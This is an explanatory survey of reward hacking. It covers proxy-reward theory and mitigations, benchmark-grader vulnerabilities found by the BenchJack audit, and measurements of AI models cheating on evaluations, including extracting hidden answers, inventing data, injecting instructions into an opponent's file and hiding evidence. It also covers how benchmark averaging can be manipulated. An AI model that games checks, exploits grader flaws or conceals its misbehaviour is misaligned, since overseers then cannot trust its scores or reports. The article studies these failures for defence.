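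The published correction concerns unhackable pairs, but the same counterexample affects a corollary about simplifications. According to the corollary, a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and no ties. But with exactly two policies, the only possible simplification makes them equal, which is trivial.

Even when a safe proxy exists, it may not be the one a designer wants. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. In each of the 12, a designer can give equal value to only one particular pair of policies without making the reward trivial.

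*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility theorem to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. It also shows what a designer gains by tolerating small reversals. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than δ in total variation, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The model and reality then can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

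[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would get a low proxy return but a very high true return, and the possibility of such a policy could be enough to make the two rewards hackable. But training a robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy, and failing to find it doesn't make the robot worse at washing dishes.

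In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. The paper therefore compares the proxy and true rewards for the states and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. It counts a reward as a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive under that policy. It defines reward hacking as a case where a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

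In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher, but cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a trained policy improves on the reference policy. The bound is positive when

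*P* > √(1 − *r*²) × *D*.

*P* is the gain in average proxy reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. *D* measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy, and is the square root of the χ² divergence. This divergence is calculated by dividing how often the agent does each thing under the trained policy by how often it does it under the reference policy, averaging this ratio over the trained policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1.

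Suppose *r* is 0.8, and the agent spends 10% of its time on something that the reference policy does 1% of the time. Then *D* is about 0.9, and the proxy gain must exceed 0.54 standard deviations. If the reference policy does the same thing only 0.01% of the time, *D* is about 10 and the gain must exceed 6 standard deviations. KL divergence, the usual penalty for language models, is less sensitive to rare behaviour and rises only from 0.14 to 0.60 between the two cases.

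This result suggests training on the proxy return minus a multiple of *D*. The usual KL penalty compares only how the trained policy and the reference policy choose actions, and small differences in those choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty captures this change because it compares the states that the two policies reach.

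The table shows median true returns over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
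| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every environment. The χ² penalty closed more than 80% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11% of it in the pandemic simulation. For the language model, the χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty using the true return, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

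The correlation can change when the ranking of policies doesn't. Suppose a robot alternates between picking up a parcel, for a true reward of 0, and delivering it, for a reward of 1. Now suppose we add potential-based shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 when the robot is carrying a parcel and 0 when it isn't. Picking up then earns 0.9 and delivering earns 0. The shaped reward ranks policies the same way as the true one, but under a reference policy that only alternates between these actions, the two rewards have a correlation of −1. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would reject this proxy, although it is completely safe.

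Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*). They derive the exact worst case, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can be looser. Some algebra shows that for any policy with a positive proxy gain, one bound is positive exactly when the other is. The newer method can therefore choose a policy that does better in the worst case, but its bound doesn't certify any more policies as improvements on the reference policy.

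In tests on the same five environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns, which the method optimizes, and competitive true returns. The method needs a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues, who used values from 0.3 to 0.9, say there is no principled way to choose the best one. A correlation also gives no information about actions that the reference policy never takes. The true reward for those actions could be arbitrarily bad, so both guarantees exclude policies that take them.

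### Stopping before the true return falls

Another approach is to limit how far training optimizes the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimizing a proxy often raises the true return at first and then lowers it.

Suppose a robot can clean and can spray air freshener, each by an amount from 0 to 1. The proxy return is 2 × cleaning + freshener, because a sensor detects a fresh smell. The owner dislikes the spray, so the true return is 2 × cleaning − freshener. If training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it adds two units of cleaning for each unit of freshener. Once cleaning reaches its maximum of 1, only the freshener can increase.

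| Stage of training | Cleaning | Freshener | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as an angle, after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards are equivalent, so it avoids the problem with correlation in the parcel example. Their rule is to stop optimizing when the proxy gain per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value, where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible.

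In the example, the angle is about 53° and the proxy initially rises by 2.24 per unit of change, so the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or about 1.79. When only the freshener can increase, the gain drops to 1, which is below the threshold, and training stops at the best point in the table. If the proxy had been correct about how much the owner liked the spray, stopping there would have lost 0.5 of a possible 3.

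Karwowski and colleagues tested many randomly generated pairs of rewards in small environments. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, so hackable pairs often caused no such fall. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. If θ is set too low, the rule may give no protection.

A designer who can occasionally measure the true return may not need to know θ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of ways to strengthen a proxy's influence, the true return changes direction at most once as that influence grows. If the return rises and then starts to fall, strengthening the proxy's influence further won't bring it back up. Noisy measurements may make it hard to tell when the fall has begun, though.

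### Repairing the proxy from feedback

A designer can try to correct a faulty proxy instead of limiting training on it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy, then ask which is better, a path from that policy or one from a reference policy. They use the answers to learn a correction, add it to the proxy, and repeat.

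The answers alone don't determine how to correct the proxy. If someone prefers ordinary driving to a blocked on-ramp, the method could raise the reward for driving or lower the reward for blocking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the reward for blocking, because proxies often reward bad behaviour too much. They also discourage changing the reward for paths that the proxy already ranks correctly. They relax both of these preferences as training continues, in case the proxy has other kinds of faults.

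In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and tomato watering, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. This held even when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method works with people's judgements.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, the repaired reward and the true one are unhackable, but only over a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. For that set, unhackable means that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of every pair of paths that the two policies can produce. The repaired reward can still fail for other policies. In the glucose simulation, the true return eventually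 fell when a policy was trained on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process.

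## Which cheap changes have AI agents used to raise their scores?

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the letter of its objective without achieving what the designer intended. In one, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people scored its attempts by what they saw through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it looked as if it had grasped the object.

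Another agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. A simulated robot learning to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because they result from a false assumption about the environment. For instance, the designer of a traffic-routing system might not consider whether the software it runs on has security holes.

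### What the agents altered

Each kind of alteration calls for a different defence, so the table sorts cases by what the agent alters.

| What the agent alters | Example | What the score depends on | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record the grader reads | A robot hand hovers in front of an object | Whether the hand appears to hold the object | A hand that holds the object |
| The grading code | An answer contains code that the grader runs | The result of the altered comparison | A correct answer |
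| The source of the answer | A coding model copies a known fix | Whether the fix passes the tests | A model that can work out the fix |
| The surrounding environment | A player adds text to its opponent's instructions | Whether the player wins | Skilful play |

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In a data-entry task, one of the files describing the work is empty, and the checking script tests only whether every answer is there in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and invented a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a customer-service chatbot is supposed to end each conversation with a link for rating its performance, but it can raise its average rating by leaving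 out the link when a customer is angry.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that part of the grader for AgentBench, a set of tests for general-purpose agents, ran submitted answers as program code. An answer could therefore change how the grader compared answers with the solutions, and the resulting score would not measure whether the answers were right.

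A model can also raise its score by looking up the answers, without changing the grader. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories, which contained the later fixes. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%.

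*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the agent's environment. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a file whose contents the game passed to the model's opponent. It decided to write an instruction in the file telling the opponent to accept any offer, even zero dollars.

The Lego case fits none of these kinds. The block's bottom face really was high, and the agent changed nothing except the block it was supposed to move. The reward was at fault because it omitted conditions such as keeping the block upright. Answers that gain marks through padding or style are similar, since they don't change the grader either.

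### When the reward itself is open to change

An agent acting in the real world might be able to affect its own reward function, because the function has to be stored somewhere, such as in a computer's memory. Designers usually assume that it can't. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function or with the information that the function receives. The hovering hand comes close to tampering with the information, since it changed what the judges could see. The boat that circled for points wasn't tampering, because the game's scoring worked as its programmers had written it.

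Everitt and colleagues use an example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is

*a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds, so *a*, the reward per diamond in the goal area, should be 1, and *b*, the reward per rock, should be −1. The stored values start at *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, but they change to the intended ones if the agent passes the user. The agent can also flip the sign of *a* by stepping on one square and the sign of *b* by stepping on another. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will make both values 1 and collect both diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

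Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with four other designs.

| Design | How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will receive, including after tampering | Sets *a* and *b* to 1 and collects both |
| Current reward, foreseeing changes | By its present reward function, knowing that its later actions will follow whatever function it has then | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
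| Current reward, ignoring changes | By its present reward function, as if it would always keep it | Neither avoids the user nor flips the values, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Works out that this function would reward diamonds, and collects them |

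The two designs that use the current reward pass a version of the survival test, because the agent's present evaluation of any given course of events stays the same even if it later alters the stored values. But this isn't enough, because the agent that foresees changes still protects a faulty reward from correction. It has no reason to inflate its reward, but a corrected reward would lead it to stop collecting rocks.

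These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which may not hold in practice. If other parties can inspect the reward function, the agent might alter it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Designs that learn from the user remove the agent's incentive to corrupt the user's answers, but the agent still has an incentive to obtain them. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

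### An audit of ten benchmarks

Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly could not tamper seriously. But coding agents now often work on the same machine as the program that grades them. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack to test how vulnerable benchmarks are. It directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's grading method, search for eight classes of flaw, and devise a way to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The attack must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test.

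The audit covered ten benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks in total, in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and desktop computing. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, the attack worked on every task in one subset, but its overall success rate was below 90%.

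The table's last column counts the benchmarks where a class was among the main flaws behind the attack. Some benchmarks had two.

| Class of flaw | What it means | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have written | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solutions | 2 |
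| Running the agent's code in the grader | Submitted text can change the grading program | 2 |
| Weak string matching | Any answer that contains the right words passes | 1 |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The check tests something easier than the task | 1 |
| Instructions to an AI judge | The answer can include directions to the model grading it | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need | 0 |

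SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the submitted code, so that code can change the reported test results and raise the score without fixing the bug. FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, reads its score from a file in a folder the agent can write to.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. One flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that affect one each. Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that submits nothing. If it scores above zero on any task, that task's check doesn't measure whether the agent did the work.

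The audit shows which attacks are possible, but not how often models use them. BenchJack had instructions to look for attacks and had time to study each benchmark's code, whereas a model taking the test normally has instructions to solve the tasks. A near-perfect score for BenchJack means that a benchmark's published scores alone can't rule out cheating, not that those scores are false.

### What repeated patching achieved

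Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again on the repaired versions. The repairs almost always blocked the original attacks, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the ten repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Testing only the original attacks would therefore have overstated how well the repairs worked. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line use, remained highly exploitable.

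The four benchmarks where the first repair had helped went through three rounds of attack and repair. The exploitable share fell from near 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop computing. BenchJack could no longer find an attack on those two, but a stronger attacker might.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, new checks can't separate them, and someone has to rebuild the benchmark. This seems right for the worst cases, but the line between fatal and repairable flaws is less clear than they suggest. They list isolation failure as a main flaw of SWE-bench Pro, yet count that benchmark among the four without a fatal design flaw. It seems people learned whether a flaw was fatal only when they tried to repair it.

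### How often models cheat

To measure how often models cheat, evaluators must test models that haven't been told to attack the benchmark. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but didn't publish a percentage.

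METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mainly on how METR treated the runs where the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
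| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Estimates from the same runs of the same model thus differ by a factor of more than 20. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks in the set are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

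According to Roth and colleagues, an earlier METR report, from 2025, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Wang and colleagues summarize the same report as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 2026 result, and METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

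A model could also lower its rate of detected cheating without becoming more honest. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Models already show signs of concealment. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and Wang and colleagues cite a case where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview deleted the code it had used to cheat.

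### Planting shortcuts where graders can see them

Detecting cheating usually means having people or another AI model read through what an agent did, which is slow or unreliable. Roth and colleagues avoid this by planting the shortcuts themselves. They took 21 text-based games, gave the player access to a simulated file system, and recorded automatically whenever it used one of the shortcuts hidden there. Their leaderboard gives two figures for each model:

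- The hack rate is the share of sequences of three games in which the model used a shortcut at least once.
- The hack-free win rate is the share of games the model won, among those where it used no shortcut.

Across 12 models, the hack rate averaged 17.2% and the hack-free win rate averaged 52.1%. One hack in three games is enough to count toward the hack rate, so the share of individual games with a hack can be lower. For example, a model that hacked in 6% of games, independently each time, would have a hack rate of about 17%.

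| Planted shortcut | Average hack rate | Range across models | Average hack-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file that contains the solution | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% | 61.1% |
| Using a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% | 55.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% | 46.0% |
| Adding to the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% | 45.5% |

How often a model used one shortcut poorly predicted how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never read a solution file but used bugs in 28% of its sequences. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of its sequences but added to them in 5.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the last row's average, since no other model exceeded 5.7% in that row.

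The hack-free win rate has the same weakness as METR's option of discarding runs. If a model takes shortcuts mainly in the games that are hardest for it, the remaining games are easier than average, and the rate overstates how often it would win without shortcuts.

The hack rate may also include some innocent behaviour. According to the model's instructions, it has access to the files, and in the single-player games using them doesn't count as a turn. Nothing in the instructions forbids reading a file that happens to contain the solution. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent might open such a file out of curiosity, but they also print reasoning in which models describe their actions as cheating or an exploit.

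### Harder tasks and cheaper shortcuts

In the earlier exam example, the weakest candidates didn't use tricks because each extra point took more effort and they needed too many points. With many of the shortcuts here, the effort doesn't grow with the gain. For example, reading a solution file takes the same effort whether the puzzle is easy or hard, so its advantage over honest play is larger on harder puzzles.

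Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. In the word game Wordle, they cut the allowed guesses from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, they went from three disks to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. In a sliding-tile puzzle, they shuffled the tiles more. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single model's result.

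Another Wordle test varied how hard the solution file was to find and use, from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it and placing it in a crowded set of folders. Hack rates fell as the difficulty increased. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt gave its location, and never did at any other level.

A shortcut also takes less effort to use once a model has found it. When models played ten Wordle games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several games before their first hack, but after that they almost always hacked again. They no longer had to search for a hack, although their earlier behavior may also have made them more likely to continue in the same way.

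### Does more capability mean more gaming?

Krakovna and colleagues predicted that better learning algorithms would need better specifications, because such algorithms can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones miss. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested part of this idea on four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Many tasks in such training involve code, so the models may have learned similar tricks from them.

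Part of the increase reflects ability rather than willingness, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in complicated settings such as data entry to cheat. Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

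Capability alone doesn't explain why some models hack more than others. In Roth and colleagues' results, the correlation between a model's hack rate and its hack-free win rate is only about 0.3, and it almost disappears without the weakest player, Gemma 4. GPT-5.4 had a hack rate of 8.5%, compared with 16% for the older o3. Models of similar ability can evidently have quite different hack rates, which suggests that training can reduce hacking as well as increase it.

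### Telling models not to cheat

Stricter instructions reduced hacking in all five models that Roth and colleagues tested, but didn't eliminate it. Hack rates were highest when the prompt only asked the model to win, lower when it also told the model to follow the rules, and lowest when it explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Raising the stakes had little effect, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less when the prompt threatened punishment or replacement for losing.

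Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried more specific warnings, which named the trick that each setting allowed. These nearly eliminated gaming in a sales task, where models had been logging invalid sales to reach a quota. They had much less effect in the coding tasks, where one test was wrong and a model could pass it only by writing a program that gave a wrong answer. Such precise warnings will rarely be available in practice, because a developer who could name every trick in advance could also fix the checks.

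Making honesty easier sometimes worked as well as forbidding dishonesty. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the data-entry task to skip anything they couldn't do, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. A similar option was less effective in the coding tasks. Across the three settings where they tried it, gaming fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

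## Do benchmark averages and rankings survive changes to the set of tests?

A model's rank can change even if nobody cheats and the model stays the same, because whoever reports the results chooses which tests to include, how to put the scores on a common scale and how to average them. Making these choices takes almost no effort, and a developer or a benchmark's author can make them after seeing the scores.

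### Each baseline favours itself

Suppose computer A runs two test programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and computer B runs each in 20. A vendor might divide each running time by a baseline machine's time on the same program, then average the ratios, so that a lower score is better.

| Computer | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean ratio, A as baseline | Mean ratio, B as baseline | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
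| A | 10 s | 40 s | 1 | 1.25 | 50 s |
| B | 20 s | 20 s | 1.25 | 1 | 40 s |

With A as the baseline, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. With B as the baseline, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower. Each vendor can therefore publish a correctly calculated average that favors its own machine by using that machine as the baseline.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* ratios. In this example, the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 with either baseline, so the machines tie.

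In *Measurement of Pollution*, Roberts (2009) repeats one of their examples, which uses real run times for three machines on five programs. With machine R as the baseline, the arithmetic means are 1.00 for R, 1.01 for M and 1.07 for Z, so R looks fastest. With M as the baseline, R's mean is 1.32 and R looks slowest. The geometric mean puts Z just ahead of M with either baseline. Roberts treats higher figures as better even though these are run times, but the arithmetic-mean winner changes with the baseline under that reading too.

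### When only the geometric mean will do

Roberts had helped to prove a general result behind this advice. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied rules that merge several judgements into one number. For positive scores on ratio scales, where only the unit is arbitrary, the geometric mean is the only rule *F* that meets these conditions:

- Changing the unit of any test, independently of the others, only changes the unit of the merged score.
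- *F* is continuous, so a tiny change in a score can't make the result jump.
- If every test gives the same score, the merged score is that score.
- The order of the tests doesn't matter.

The first condition does most of the work. Multiplying the scores by *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ must multiply the result by some factor that doesn't depend on the scores. Setting every score to 1 shows that this factor is *F*(*k*₁, …, *k*ₙ)/*F*(1, …, 1). Apart from a constant, *F* therefore turns products into products, and a continuous function does this only if it has the form

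*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *a* × *x*₁^*c*₁ × … × *x*ₙ^*c*ₙ.

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) gives this general form. The third condition makes *a* equal to 1 and the powers add up to 1, and the fourth makes the powers equal. Without the fourth, weighted geometric means are also possible, so a benchmark's author could still favour a system by choosing the weights.

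Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent across baselines but "consistently wrong". Smith measures speed by the time a machine needs for a given amount of work. In the first example, B takes a total of 40 seconds to run both programs and A takes 50, yet their geometric means are equal. Since all the times are in seconds, there is no need to allow a different unit for each test, and the theorem's first condition is too strong.

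The geometric mean and the total time can rank machines very differently. Among Roberts's three machines, Z has the best geometric mean, but its total time on the five programs is nearly twice M's. However, a single program accounts for more than 96% of every machine's total, so the total mostly measures that program. Smith proposes weighting the programs by their share of the real workload, adding the times, and normalizing only afterwards. This keeps the choice of baseline from affecting the ranking, but it requires knowing the workload.

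When scores are percentages, the geometric mean can also rank models differently depending on whether it averages accuracies or error rates. Suppose one model gets 98% and 50% on two tests, and another gets 90% and 60%. The geometric means of their accuracies are 70% and 73%, so the second model leads. The first model's error rates are 2% and 50%, and the second's are 10% and 40%. The geometric means of these error rates are 10% and 20%, so the first model now leads. The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way, because the mean error is always 100% minus the mean accuracy.

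*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) takes the arithmetic mean of seven benchmark scores but the geometric mean of energy use, so that the tests that use the most energy don't dominate. By Smith's argument, a company that pays for electricity would want the total energy use for its own mix of tasks.

### Counting a skill twice

Averages of either kind also depend on how many tests cover the same skill. Say model P scores 80 on a coding test and 40 on a reading test, while Q scores 50 and 60. P has the higher mean, 60 to 55. Adding a second reading test with the same scores puts Q ahead, 56.7 to 53.3.

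The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes, has this weakness. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer then finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the method works from a model's average on each benchmark, every benchmark counts once, however many questions it has. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty is essentially the same as doubling its weight, though the questions and answers are unchanged.

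They suggest fitting the results for individual questions where these are available. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference, but copying its questions still would, and a benchmark with 16,000 questions would far outweigh one with a few hundred.

The mix of benchmarks matters because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude models' index scores, and adding image benchmarks to lower them.

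### Letting a game choose the weights

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduces Nash averaging, a method designed to ignore redundant tests and agents so that evaluators can include all the ones they have. It treats the table of scores as a game in which one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a test and wants a low one. The method weights each test by the probability that the second player picks it at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

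The equilibrium weights are 0.4 for the coding test and 0.6 for the reading test. P scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56, and Q also scores 56. Copying the reading test splits its weight into 0.3 for each copy, and the ratings stay the same.

| Tests included | Ordinary mean, P and Q | Nash average, P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and reading | 60 and 55 | 56 and 56 |
| The same, with reading counted twice | 53.3 and 56.7 | 56 and 56 |
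| The same two, plus an easy test (95 and 90) | 71.7 and 66.7 | 56 and 56 |
| The same two, plus a very hard test (10 and 12) | 43.3 and 40.7 | 10 and 12 |

The last row shows that a ranking unaffected by copies of existing tests can still change when a new test is added. The test-picker puts all its weight on the hardest test, so a 2-point difference on that test decides the ranking. A benchmark author could exploit this by adding one nearly impossible test on which a favoured model does slightly better.

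The method also requires scores that are comparable across tests. If the author subtracts 60 from every coding score, coding becomes the lower-scoring test for both models and gets all the weight, so P wins by 30 points. An ordinary mean would keep the same gap between P and Q.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) doesn't adopt methods that ignore copies of tasks, for two related reasons. Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and ignoring copies leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. A benchmark may include three reading tests by accident or because its author considers reading three times as important, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

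Ties in a Nash average also need careful interpretation, because every model that the model-picker uses at equilibrium gets the same rating. P and Q tie at 56 because each is strong where the other is weak, although their scores differ by 30 points on one test and 20 on the other. The same caution applies to Balduzzi and colleagues' Nash average for Atari video games, in which human players tied with the best agents. They took the tie to suggest that agents hadn't yet surpassed people.

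Nash averaging can also rate agents that play each other. The usual alternative is Elo, the system used in chess, which gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. An agent's Elo rating can rise if someone enters many copies of an opponent it beats. Elo also fails when agents beat each other in a cycle. In a Go example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one version of AlphaGo beat a second 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo wrongly favoured the second version of AlphaGo over the first.

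Later work extended the approach to games with more than two players, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) reports that a 2022 extension called payoff ratings does not guarantee that copies have no effect, and presents a general method that does.

### Diverse tests make fragile rankings

A benchmark can avoid units by ranking the models on each test and averaging the ranks, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on two tests and B beats A on a third, so A has the better mean rank. Then two weaker models are added, which rank below both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, and B's become 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed. B's developer could cause this by submitting two such models.

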